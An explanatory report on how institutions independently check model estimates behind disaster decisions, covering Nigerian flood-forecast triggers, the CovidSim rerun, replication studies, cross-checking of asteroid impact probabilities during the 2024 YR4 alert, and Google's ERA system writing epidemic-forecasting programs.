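# Keeping independent human capacity to verify AI estimates for catastrophic decisions

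## What does it take to check an estimate independently?

Governments and relief agencies often have to act before a disaster happens, and they rely on computer models to estimate things like the chance that an asteroid will hit, the number of hospital beds an epidemic will fill, or the height of a river next week. Machine learning now produces some of these estimates, and AI systems have begun to write some of the forecasting programs. Independent verification means finding out whether an estimate is wrong without relying on whoever produced it.

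A decision can depend directly on one number, as a 2025 flood in Nigeria shows. In early September, a forecast put the flow of the Benue River at Wuroboki, in the northeast, at 3,132 cubic meters per second or more within five days. The forecast crossed a threshold that the government and aid agencies had set in advance, which released money, according to the World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025). Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) puts the total at $7 million, part of which went to households as cash, about $135 each, to spend before the water arrived. The flood came as predicted, according to *Nigeria*, a workshop report from OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid.

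Nigeria's own hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecast before the release, as Anticipation Hub (2025) reported that week. How much a confirmation adds depends on what the agencies checked. An official might only open the same forecast chart and agree that the line is above the threshold. Running another model, on rain and river measurements from another source, tests the forecast itself and is a more independent check. Two estimates are independent to the degree that they would not be wrong for the same reason. They can be independent in some ways and not others. For example, they can draw on separate data but share a method, or run on separate code written by colleagues in one office.

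### Models and tests

The Benue number came from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European service built around a mechanistic model, which computes an outcome from stated causes. Here, rain falls, the soil absorbs part of it, and the rest runs into channels. Because these causes are physical, the model is also called physics-based. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) feeds an ensemble weather forecast into LISFLOOD, an open-source river model. An ensemble combines forecasts from several models, or from several runs of one model, into one forecast. The spread among the runs gives a rough measure of how uncertain the river forecast is.

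The Nigerian framework also draws on Google's Flood Hub, which uses a machine-learning model. Training fits the model to past data, and nobody writes down causes such as how soil holds water. In the design that *Challenges and opportunities of ML and explainable AI in large-sample hydrology* describes, one neural network takes in a year of past weather and fixed facts about the terrain. It passes its internal state to a second network, which steps through seven days of forecast weather and outputs a probability distribution for the river's flow at each step. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* that the system's warnings up to five days ahead, on rivers without gauges, were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, or better. Aid agencies already act on Google's forecasts. Diaz and Royz describe a project in the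 same Nigerian state in which the forecasts helped release cash for 3,000 households.

An AI-written model is a forecasting program that an AI system designed and coded, whatever method it uses. It may be a page of ordinary equations that any epidemiologist can follow. A learned model may have readable code written by human programmers, but reading that code reveals little because the model's behavior depends on a mass of fitted numbers. Real systems mix the types. In 2025 ECMWF began feeding GloFAS with weather from AIFS, its learned weather model, so "physics-based" no longer describes the whole chain behind a GloFAS number.

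Forecasters test all of these models in two ways. In a retrospective test, the model forecasts events that have already happened. This takes few resources and can cover decades, and ECMWF publishes sets of such "reforecasts" for GloFAS. But the developers know the outcomes and may tune the model toward them, perhaps without noticing. The data may also include corrections that forecasters didn't have at the time. Using a data snapshot, a stored copy of the data as they stood on a given date, keeps out later corrections but doesn't prevent tuning. A prospective test, in which forecasters file their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, avoids both problems but requires waiting for the events. The Benue forecast passed a prospective test, but that test covered only one flood.

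### A ladder of checks

Checks on an estimate form a rough ladder, from repeating the same calculation to starting again from nothing. Everything above the bottom rung counts as replication, which means reaching the estimate again by separate work. (Social scientists often keep the word for tests on new data.)

| Check | Mistakes it can find | Mistakes it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code on the same data | Missing files, copying slips, published figures that the code does not produce | Bugs, wrong inputs and wrong theory, all of which simply repeat |
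| Rewrite the code from its description | Programming errors, steps the description leaves out | Errors in the description or the data |
| Use a different method on the same data | Results that depend on one analyst's choices | Faulty or unrepresentative data |
| Use different data | Bad measurements, patterns that arose by chance | Bias in a method that both studies share |
| Bring in a different team with its own method and data | Most of the above, plus the habits of one group | Assumptions common to the whole field |

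The best-known rerun of recent years was of CovidSim, the epidemic simulation behind Imperial College London's "Report 9" of March 2020, which influenced Britain's decision to lock down. Software engineers had called the code "horrible", but Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran it independently and reproduced the results, according to Imperial's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. Chawla, in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, pointed out that this check did not review the simulation's scientific accuracy. That distinction mattered because Report 9 had predicted only about half the deaths that occurred, even in the scenarios closest to what the government actually did, according to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*.

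The rerun could not have caught this, because the fault does not seem to have been in the code. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* finds that the same program would have forecast the epidemic well with a higher starting value for one input, R0, the average number of people one case infects in a population without immunity. The study that CWI reports also needed the code, but used it to test how the results depend on the inputs. It varied the inputs systematically and found that three of the 940 accounted for half of the variation in the results.

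Even rerunning an estimate is harder when it comes from a learned model. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) explains that the training data may be restricted or proprietary, training may involve randomness, and other researchers may lack the computing power. The society concludes that exact repetition is no longer a realistic general standard and that regulators should ask how stable results are across plausible variations. This seems right for retraining a model from scratch but too pessimistic for rerunning a finished one. An agency that holds the fitted parameters, the inputs and any random seeds can usually repeat a given forecast closely, which is often the kind of repetition needed to audit a single decision.

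In an experiment reported in *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025), checkers reproduced results less reliably when they had a description but not the code. The researchers asked 85 teams to reproduce the numbers in one published study of immigration and policy preferences, starting from the same data. They randomly gave some teams the original code and others only a description of the methods and results. With the code, 95.7% of the results matched the original in sign and statistical significance, compared with 89.3% without it. Agreement to the second decimal place fell from 76.9% to 48.1%. Some of the mismatches came from the teams' own mistakes, so a failed reproduction does not by itself show that the original is wrong.

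Larger samples also show that checkers reproduce fewer results when they have less of the original material. SCORE, a program in which 865 researchers examined published claims in the social and behavioral sciences, looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them for 24%. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 91% of the papers tested reproduced at least approximately when both data and code were available. When checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, 38% did. For papers with data but no code, the accepted manuscript of *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives 73%. Part of this gap may arise because more careful authors are more willing to share. The experiment by Breznau and colleagues used random assignment, which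 rules out that explanation for the smaller gap it found.

SCORE gave each of 100 papers to at least five analysts, who used the same data but chose their own methods. Of their analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, but only 34% produced a number within a narrow band around the original. The first figure matters more for most academic purposes, but the second may well matter more for a decision with a numerical trigger, since a river forecast slightly below the threshold would not trigger any action.

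Repeating studies with new data was the hardest test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated by the usual criterion, as did 151 of the 274 claims tested, and that effects were on average less than half their original size. These rates come from surveys and experiments on people and shouldn't be applied to river models. SCORE's combined analysis found that success on one kind of check is only weakly related to success on another. That finding probably does apply to river models, so passing an easier check is poor evidence that a model would pass a harder one.

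The "new data" must also be measurements of the world, because two models can agree perfectly and both be wrong. A test near Babahoyo, a flood-prone city in Ecuador, had no continuous local record of river flow. *Historical hydrometric context and explainable multi-horizon evaluation of a GloFAS-derived discharge product* therefore treats its result as a measure of how well one model reproduces the output of another.

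GloFAS and Flood Hub come close to the most independent kind of check, because separate teams built them using very different methods. But both rely on weather forecasts, so both can be wrong if the rain falls somewhere other than predicted. When two such systems disagree, someone has to check the inputs and the code to find the fault.

### Why a track record cannot settle rare risks

Looking at how often a model has been right can substitute for an independent check of its forecasts of tomorrow's rain, but rare disasters provide too few cases to judge its accuracy this way.

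Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a dam-breaking flood at 1%, and a critic thinks it is 3%. The two agree to count floods and to reject the model's figure if there are too many. They want a one-sided 5% test, meaning that if 1% is right they will wrongly reject it no more than 5% of the time. They also want 80% power, meaning that if 3% is right they will detect this four times in five. The normal approximation gives the number of independent years they need:

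n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236

In this formula, 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The square roots measure the year-to-year scatter under each hypothesis, and the denominator is the gap between the two risks. The result is about 240 years. Over that period, we would expect two or three floods if the model's figure is right and about seven if the critic's is.

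Because floods come in whole numbers, the exact calculation calls for a somewhat longer record. With 262 years of data, rejecting the estimate at six or more floods gives a false-alarm rate of 4.96% and a power of 79.98%, just under the 80% target. Reaching 80% takes 301 years and a threshold of seven floods.

Real records are far shorter. The chance of thirty years without a flood is 74% if the yearly risk is 1% and 40% if it is 3%, so a flood-free thirty-year record favors the lower figure by less than two to one. Pooling ten years of records from twenty-four rivers gives 240 river-years, but these are worth less than 240 independent observations because one wet season can flood many neighboring rivers at once. The risk also changes over three centuries as people build dams and the climate warms. Some threats have no record of repeated trials to check against. Asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers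 briefly gave about a 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, will either hit or miss once.

A record of ordinary events can still help check an estimate of an extreme one. Daily rain forecasts test a flood model's weather input, and moderate floods test its river routing. But applying these results to an extreme flood requires an argument that the same processes still govern the river when it is far out of its banks, and only someone who can examine the model's parts can judge that argument.

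### The five parts of verification capacity

Verification capacity is the people, code, data, computing power and authority an institution needs to test an estimate without relying on whoever produced it. For example, a hydrologist in Nigeria who doubts the 3,132 figure might have two days to check it before the money is sent.

The code is easy to get in this case because LISFLOOD is open source. If it were a trade secret, the hydrologist could do little more than compare outputs. The check also needs the weather forecast used in that particular run, and recent gauge readings from the Benue to show whether the model correctly represents the river's current state. Finally, it needs an exact statement of the claim. The World Food Programme's account puts the forecast flow within five days, but its next sentence gives the framework's trigger a lead time of 14 to 20 days, so an outsider would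 first have to ask which forecast counted.

An independent check requires enough computing power to finish before the deadline. Eglen reran the CovidSim simulations on a high-performance computer at Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, with a colleague's help. A hydrologist who has the right files but only a laptop might not finish running the ensemble until after the flood.

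People may be the scarcest requirement. Katch (2026) writes in *From Pilot to Policy* that few low- and middle-income countries have reliable, sufficiently detailed national forecasts or the capacity to develop monitoring systems. Half of the first 30 countries in the UN's early-warning initiative had only basic monitoring and forecasting capability. If our hydrologist has left for another job, open code and a full archive go unused. Rich countries have the staff but do not always place them where they can check independently. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found that the analyst who checked a department's model usually worked in the same team as the analyst who built it. In one department's accounts, the auditors found an £800 million error in a model that nobody had independently verified.

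Those auditors could demand the model, and the department corrected the figure before publishing its accounts. They had authority, meaning the power to obtain the files and to have their answer affect the decision. If a hydrologist correctly finds by the second evening that the forecast is far too high, but has no right to delay the payment or make the producer respond, the finding changes nothing. The British government had a similar gap at its center. Departments classed 962 models as business-critical, but the National Audit Office could not identify any one body responsible for making sure that departments followed the guidance on checking them.

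## How do asteroid impact calculations check one another?

Three centers calculate the chance that a known asteroid will hit Earth, and they compare their results every day. NASA runs a system called Sentry at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. The European Space Agency (ESA) runs Aegis from a center near Rome, and NEODyS, a service that began at the University of Pisa, runs Clomon-2. All three systems are mechanistic models built on the laws of motion. They have separate teams and code and partly different methods, but they start from nearly the same data.

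### From points of light to a probability

An asteroid appears in a telescope image as a point or a short streak. The observer measures its position against the background stars, notes the time, and sends both to the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which collects these measurements from around the world.

Each center then looks for the orbit that fits the measurements best. Six numbers define an orbit: three for the asteroid's position at some moment and three for its velocity. The program starts from a guess, computes where the asteroid should have appeared at each observation, and compares this with where observers saw it. Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues (2024), in *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System*, describe how Aegis adjusts the six numbers to make this quantity as small as possible:

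Q = (1/m) ξᵀWξ

Here m is the number of measurements, ξ is the list of differences between observed and computed positions, and W gives more weight to the more precise measurements. The calculation includes the gravity of the Sun, the planets, the Moon, Pluto and 16 large asteroids, with corrections for relativity.

Because every measurement has some error, many slightly different orbits fit the observations almost as well as the best one. Together they form the uncertainty region, which grows over time, mostly along the orbit. If an asteroid takes slightly longer to circle the Sun than estimated, it falls further behind its predicted position on every lap, so after some years the region stretches into a thin curved band, which Vavilov and Hestroffer (2025) compare to a banana in *NEOForCE*.

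Last, the program calculates how much of this region runs into Earth. It draws a plane through Earth at right angles to the asteroid's approach and marks a disk on it as the target. The disk is wider than the planet because Earth's gravity pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise just miss. Its radius is R√(1 + vₑ²/v∞²), where R is Earth's radius, vₑ is the escape velocity of 11.2 km/s, and v∞ is the asteroid's speed relative to Earth before Earth's gravity accelerates it. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) gives a v∞ of 13 km/s for that asteroid, which makes the target about 16,800 km wide, compared with about 12,700 km for Earth.

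A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how the probability behaves as measurements improve. Suppose the target is w = 16,000 km wide and the best estimate has the asteroid passing d = 100,000 km from Earth's center. If errors along the band follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the impact probability is roughly

P ≈ w ÷ (σ√(2π)) × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

| Uncertainty (σ) | P if the best estimate misses by 100,000 km | P if the best estimate hits Earth's center |
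|---|---|---|
| 200,000 km | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 km | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 30,000 km | 0.08% | 21% |

(Integrating over the full width of the target changes 0.08% to 0.09% and leaves the other rounded figures as they are.)

In the middle column, the predicted path never changes. The first improvement in the measurements rules out many distant orbits, but Earth is still well inside the remaining region, so it takes up a larger share of it. The probability peaks when σ equals d. With further measurements, Earth ends up in the far tail of the curve, and the probability drops sharply. Real cases are less smooth because new data also move the best estimate. But a rise followed by a fall is normal for an asteroid that is going to miss, and it doesn't mean anyone made a mistake.

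### Different ways to search for an impact

The most direct way to estimate the probability is to draw random orbits from the uncertainty region, follow each one into the future, and count how many hit Earth. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, makes few assumptions but takes a lot of computing. Vavilov and Hestroffer give the rule that estimating a probability P to within about 30% takes around 10/P orbits. A one-in-ten-million risk would need 100 million orbits, which is too many to run routinely for every asteroid.

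NEODyS and ESA reduce the work by searching along a single line, the "line of variations," which runs through the uncertainty region in the direction in which the orbit is least certain. The Aegis program places sample orbits, called virtual asteroids, along this line and follows each for 100 years. It records every pass within 0.2 astronomical units of Earth (a fifth of the average distance from Earth to the Sun). If two neighboring virtual asteroids pass on opposite sides of Earth, an orbit between them might hit Earth, so the program searches the gap. The method can fail when an asteroid drifts past Earth very slowly, or when repeated encounters fold the line into a complicated shape.

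NASA's newer system, Sentry-II, starts with 10,000 virtual asteroids drawn from the whole region instead of a line. For each group of close passes, it adds a made-up measurement, or pseudo-observation, that puts the asteroid at Earth on that date, then fits the orbit again. If an impacting orbit is compatible with the real measurements, the fit usually moves toward it. Otherwise, the fit settles on a near miss or fails to converge. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley, 2021) shows both outcomes for asteroid 2000 SB45. For 2080, the fit started from an orbit passing 75,000 km from Earth's center and had essentially reached an impact after two steps. For 2073, it stopped at a miss of about 10,000 km.

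The program uses the made-up measurement only to find where impacting orbits lie. It then samples orbits from that small area and weights each one by its probability under the real data, so the measurement does not inflate the impact probability.

Roa and colleagues checked Sentry-II and the original Sentry, which used the line of variations, against Monte Carlo runs of ten million orbits per asteroid. Most results agreed, but for 2012 HG2 the original Sentry gave a total impact probability of 0.28%, while Sentry-II and the Monte Carlo run both gave 0.17%.

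ESA and NEODyS are less independent of each other than either is of NASA. A company founded by members of the Pisa group developed ESA's Aegis system from the older NEODyS software. ESA then compared Aegis with NEODyS for about two years and put Aegis into service only when their results agreed well enough. Aegis has since gained a new orbit propagator and a more thorough search, but an assumption inherited from the NEODyS software could still affect both systems.

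### What each system missed

Fenucci and colleagues compared the Aegis and Sentry risk lists in 2024. The two systems' probabilities for the most likely impacts were within a factor of ten of each other in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the probability cutoff. Sentry's tended to be higher. For objects that at least one system gave more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of impact, only 55% to 61% of the comparisons were within a factor of about three.

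Sentry calculated an impact probability above one in a thousand for three objects for which Aegis found no possible impacts. Two of them, 2006 RH120 and 2010 RF12, are so small that forces other than gravity noticeably change their paths, and Aegis could not fit one component of those forces. Roa and colleagues had put the total impact probability for 2010 RF12 at 4.8%, so the impacts Aegis missed were relatively probable but not dangerous. The third object, 2020 CD3, moves so slowly relative to Earth that the line-of-variations method breaks down. ESA instead tried 100,000 Monte Carlo orbits and found impacts after 2100, but not the three that Sentry listed for 2082 to 2084. Other objects appeared only on the Aegis list. Among the more likely impacts, the largest disagreements all involved objects smaller than about 20 meters.

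Comparing the systems did not always show which was right. For 2023 VD3, which observers had followed for only two days, Aegis calculated an impact probability of 0.258% and Sentry 0.014%. For 2016 WN55, Fenucci and colleagues concluded that the data were too poor to say which result was better.

When the systems' estimates disagree, more observations can resolve differences that comparing the estimates cannot. When astronomers announced the asteroid 2023 DZ2 in March 2023, Sentry's estimate of the impact probability was 18 times that of Aegis. A day later, 25 more measurements had reduced the uncertainties in the orbit more than a hundredfold, and all three systems gave a probability of about one in a thousand. Within days, further observations ruled out the impact.

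The centers check serious results without waiting for more data. All three are supposed to verify any result above −2 on the Palermo scale before anyone publishes it. The scale compares an object's risk with the background risk from all asteroids of at least that size over the same period, and −2 means 1% of the background risk. The centers applied the rule loosely to 2023 DZ2, whose value reached about −1.1. They posted the figures without a separate validation because their results already agreed.

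A fourth system has begun to test the others. Vavilov and Hestroffer built NEOForCE at the Paris Observatory. It looks for times when Earth comes close to the banana-shaped region around each virtual asteroid, even if the virtual asteroid itself is far away. They tested it on five asteroids with many possible impact dates:

- For 2023 DO, NEOForCE found 47 possible impacts. It missed five that Sentry-II listed, all below one in ten million. Sentry-II missed 27 that NEOForCE found, including one in 2085 with a probability of about 1.8 in a million.
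- For 2008 JL3, NEOForCE missed three, all below one in 200 million. Sentry-II missed 46, the largest of them about 1.3 in a million.
- For 2000 SG344, which approaches Earth very slowly, NEOForCE found 1,363 possible impacts and Sentry-II 300. Several of those absent from NASA's list had probabilities of around one in 100,000.

The two most probable impacts that Sentry-II omits for 2023 DO and 2008 JL3 have probabilities above three in ten million, the level at which Roa and colleagues expect it to find 99% of impacts. Either Sentry-II is less complete for such objects than its designers calculated, or some of the extra impacts NEOForCE reports are errors. A Monte Carlo run could be used to test which explanation is right. By the rule above, the 2085 case would need about 5.6 million orbits, fewer than Roa and colleagues used in their own tests.

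This test covered only half of the calculation. Vavilov and Hestroffer took the orbits and uncertainty regions from NASA so that the results would be comparable. A mistake in NASA's fit would have affected NEOForCE's results too. In regular use, the system will take its orbits from a Paris Observatory database, which will make it a fuller check.

### The 2024 YR4 alert

The asteroid 2024 YR4 tested these arrangements. ATLAS, a survey funded by NASA, discovered it from Chile on December 27, 2024, two days after it passed Earth at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. All three systems soon calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032. According to Borzych, who reviewed the case for NASA, their figures were within 20% of one another. That difference was enough for the two European systems to rate the asteroid 1 on the Torino scale, a public hazard rating from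 0 to 10, while NASA's system rated it 0.

On January 8, wildfires forced JPL to close, and its servers went down for the first time in decades. Davide Farnocchia, who was calculating the asteroid's orbit there, kept working from his home in Idaho while colleagues elsewhere restored the systems. The world did not depend on a quick recovery, because the two European centers also calculated impact risks.

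Around January 21, NASA put the probability of impact at 0.5%, ESA at 0.99% and NEODyS at 0.89%. The gap was awkward because the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-endorsed collaboration of observers and modelers, issues a warning at 1%. According to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), NASA and ESA officials discussed the rising probability on January 21, and analysts from all three centers met on January 22 and 23. The analysts examined judgments about the data rather than the laws of motion, namely how each center weighted the measurements, which ones it rejected as outliers, and how it treated errors in the recorded times.

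The first measurements needed particular care because they were made when the asteroid was close to Earth, which gave them a strong influence on the long-range prediction. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observers remeasured early images with software designed for streaks. The ATLAS team also worked out where the asteroid should have been on December 25 and found a faint trail there in an old image.

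After the second analysts' meeting, the results were closer. The centers agreed that small differences were acceptable but that their estimates of the impact probability should all cross 1% at the same time. They did on January 27, and two days later IAWN issued its first impact warning outside an exercise.

Farnocchia had already simulated how future measurements might change the result. In his slides from February 4, he said the probability would likely drop below 0.1% but could exceed 20% in the worst case. The probability peaked on February 18 at 3.1% in NASA's calculation, 2.8% in ESA's and 2.3% in NEODyS's. Measurements from large telescopes then brought it down within days. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated February 24, put it at 0.004%, or one in 26,000, and gave the peak as 3.1%, the highest of the three figures.

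Farnocchia estimated that asteroids of this size hit Earth about once in 5,000 years, so an alert for a 1% chance of impact should occur about once in 50 years. Checking that rate directly would take centuries, the same problem as with floods in the previous section.

Orbits offer a way around this problem because they predict where the asteroid will appear in the sky next month or next year, as well as whether it will hit, and astronomers can check those positions. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed 2024 YR4 again, mainly to find out whether it might hit the Moon, which then had a chance of about 4%. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid was half a standard deviation from its predicted position. This was a successful prospective test of both the orbit and its stated uncertainty.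 Three groups within the team measured the images separately and obtained consistent positions. The new orbit misses the Moon's center by 22,900 km, give or take 800 km, which rules out a lunar impact.

### Did aligning the results weaken their independence?

The agreement of January 23 made the three centers' results less independent. If centers discuss which measurements to trust and then publish similar numbers, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had never spoken. They might all have accepted the same bad measurement, or one persuasive analyst might have talked the others out of a correct result. Crossing 1% together also made three separate findings more like one joint decision.

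The centers shared their reasoning about the data but, as Borzych reports, kept their own methods of calculation. Their highest estimate was about twice the lowest before the meetings and still about a third higher at the peak. The Japanese space agency, which was not one of the three centers at the January meetings, ran its own software and got similar, slightly lower probabilities throughout. A disagreement is useful only if someone investigates it, and if each center had published without talking to the others, the public would have seen three numbers and no explanation.

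The reply is mostly convincing. The independent comparison happened before the analysts met, and the figures from before the meetings are still available. The weakness is that they appear in a review published months later. If each center had to file its own time-stamped estimate before discussing it with the others, it would be clear how much of the later agreement came from the discussion.

### What the centers still share

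All the centers depend on the Minor Planet Center for optical measurements. Aegis downloads new measurements every day and checks for newly announced objects every half hour. When observers sent corrected positions for 2024 YR4, the Minor Planet Center's staff had to replace the old ones by hand, because its system normally handled replacements once a month. Borzych reports that the staff did not know at first why the corrections were arriving.

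The centers also rely on the same observers, so a telescope with a faulty clock or an outdated star catalog can cause errors in every orbit program at once. Observers reduce this risk by having more than one observatory follow an important object, and analysts reject doubtful data. For example, analysts left out a proposed 2018 sighting of 2024 YR4 because the asteroid would have been far too faint for that telescope to detect.

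Radar would have measured the distance and speed of 2024 YR4 directly, instead of its position among the stars. The Goldstone radar in California could have reached the asteroid only until about December 29, before anyone realized that it mattered. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at JPL, told Borzych that Arecibo's measurements would probably have taken the asteroid off the risk list early.

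Some of the physics has a common source too. Aegis takes the positions and masses of the planets from DE441, a set of tables that JPL produces, and corrects star-catalog errors with a method that Farnocchia helped develop. Its statistical model of measurement errors is basically the same as NASA's. Errors in the planetary tables seem unlikely to matter much, since navigators use the same family of tables to guide spacecraft to other planets. The error model is more of a concern because the January disagreement was about this kind of choice.

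Shared data also make some comparisons look better than they are. Fenucci and colleagues compared 21,285 ESA and JPL orbits for asteroids that have not yet received a permanent number. In 88% of cases, every orbital element differed by less than one combined standard deviation. But that threshold suits estimates made from separate data. Two programs that fit the same measurements should agree much more closely, even if the measurements are wrong.

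### Who checks the damage estimate?

Governments also need to know what an impact would do. The damage depends heavily on the asteroid's size, because energy grows with the cube of the diameter. The first size estimate for 2024 YR4, 40 to 90 meters, implied an elevenfold range in energy at the same density and speed. Observations from the Webb telescope later narrowed the estimate to 60 meters, plus or minus 7, which reduced the energy range to about a factor of two.

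NASA's main damage model is PAIR (Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk), developed at its Ames Research Center. PAIR simulates many possible asteroids with different sizes, densities, strengths and entry paths. For each, it estimates how the object breaks up in the atmosphere and how many people the blast, heat or tsunami would affect. Specialists at Ames began assessing 2024 YR4 during the alert, but NASA chose not to publish a map of the places at risk while the probability was low. It also asked some outside organizations to keep their public messages in line with its own. These decisions may well have prevented needless alarm, but outsiders could not check the unpublished estimates.

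Other groups have damage models, and Aegis can calculate where an asteroid might come down, so a second damage estimate is feasible. But there seems to be no rule for damage estimates like the one for impact probabilities, which requires another team to verify a serious result before officials rely on it. Exercises such as PDC27, for the 2027 Planetary Defense Conference, would be a good place to try such a rule. Organizers can give two teams the same fictional asteroid and have both file damage estimates before seeing each other's.

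### Machine learning and ten times as many asteroids

Astronomers use machine learning mainly before they calculate an orbit. Survey teams use neural networks to pick moving objects out of images and discard false detections, and ATLAS uses one to reduce the number of candidates people must review. Researchers have also trained networks to estimate the minimum distance between an asteroid's orbit and Earth's, which helps them decide which objects need a full calculation. The impact probability itself still comes from orbital mechanics, so an analyst who doubts it can trace it back through the equations to individual measurements.

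Cross-checking will become harder as surveys find more objects. Borzych expects the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due for launch no earlier than September 2027, to discover about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys do. Computing power should not be the main obstacle. NEOForCE took between about 40 minutes and 4.3 hours on two processor threads for each of its five test asteroids, which were difficult cases. A quick check of orbital distances also rules out more than half of the roughly 40,000 known objects before the full calculation begins.

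Telescope time and expert attention will be harder to expand. Many of the new objects will be small and fade quickly, and de Wit and colleagues warn that a lack of follow-up observations could limit hazard assessment. Two or three asteroids a year now reach level 1 on the Torino scale, and specialists expect that number to grow. The three centers could not hold a round of meetings like January's for every such asteroid.

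More of the sorting will therefore have to be automatic, and mistakes in it are hard to notice. If a neural network wrongly estimates that an asteroid's orbit stays far from Earth's, the object may never reach Sentry, Aegis or Clomon-2, so there will be no conflicting probabilities to reveal the mistake. Centers can guard against this by keeping their screening methods separate and by running the full calculation on a random sample of rejected objects.

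## What happened when AI-written models entered epidemic forecasting?

In 2025, researchers at Google reported that an AI system had written programs that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Two outside researchers later traced the improvement to corrected data that forecasters did not have at the time. The next winter, Google filed forecasts from a revised system before anyone knew the outcomes, and these ranked first for three diseases. Outsiders could judge both results because American epidemic forecasters had spent more than a decade building public scoreboards.

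### How a forecast hub works

Forecasters call these scoreboards forecast hubs. Many teams submit forecasts of the same quantity in the same format, and the organizers store them and score them by the same method. The CDC started its influenza hub, FluSight, in 2013 and has supported the COVID-19 Forecast Hub since March 2020, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. Another hub covers respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

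Teams from universities, companies and government agencies submit forecasts to the COVID-19 hub every week. They predict new hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. The hub combines the forecasts into an ensemble. For the week ending April 18, 2026, the ensemble gave a central estimate of about 1,600 admissions nationwide, with a 95% interval of 910 to 3,000, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026).

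*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that the CDC's flu ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year. It also finds that teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast better, though this may partly be because weaker teams drop out.

### What the weighted interval score measures

The hubs use the weighted interval score, or WIS, which penalizes a forecast for being wrong and for being vague. Lower is better. The 23 quantiles form a median and 11 intervals around it, and the score is

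WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (½αₖ × widthₖ + missₖ)] ÷ (K + ½)

Here y is the actual number of admissions, m is the median forecast, and K is the number of intervals. For each interval, α is the chance the forecaster gives to an outcome outside it, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. "Miss" is the distance from the outcome to the nearest edge of the interval, or zero if the outcome falls inside.

The table shows how this works in a version with only one interval. It compares the CDC forecast above with an invented one that has the same median but a much narrower interval.

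| Forecast | Score if 1,500 people are admitted | Score if 2,500 people are admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Median 1,600, 95% interval 910 to 3,000 | 68 | 335 |
| Median 1,600, 95% interval 1,400 to 1,800 | 40 | 773 |

In the bottom right cell, the median is off by 900, which adds 450 to the sum. The interval's width adds 10, and the outcome falls 700 outside the interval, which adds 700. Dividing the sum by 1.5 gives a score of 773. The confident forecast scores better when it is right but far worse when it is wrong.

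If a forecast gives a single number with no uncertainty, its WIS is the absolute error, so the score is in units of admissions. Large states and busy weeks therefore have the most influence on an average score.

### How ERA writes a forecasting program

Google's system is called ERA, for Empirical Research Assistance. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) described it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which *Nature* published in May 2026. ERA can work on any task that has a numerical score, and the hubs supply one. It repeats four steps:

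1. A large language model receives a description of the task, the scoring rule, the data and an existing program, and writes a new version of the program.
2. A computer runs the new program in an isolated environment.
3. The system scores the program's forecasts.
4. A search procedure chooses which of all the programs so far to improve next, and a new branch starts from there.

The fourth step keeps the system from getting stuck. ERA picks the program with the highest value of

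r + c × (1/n) × √N ÷ (1 + v)

The first term, r, rises with the program's rank among the n programs written so far. N is the total number of visits to all programs, and v is the number of visits to this one, counting its own creation and the creation of each of its descendants. Google's team set the constant c to 1. A program with one visit gets a bonus 15 times as large as one with 29 visits, so the search sometimes returns to a rarely visited program instead of refining the current best one.

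This search seems to work better than asking a language model the same question many times. On a flu-forecasting task with the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the search scored 93 (lower is better), while the best of 1,000 separate attempts scored 107. Both scores come from validation data, which developers use to choose among programs, so they are better evidence of how well the search works than of how well the programs would forecast a new season.

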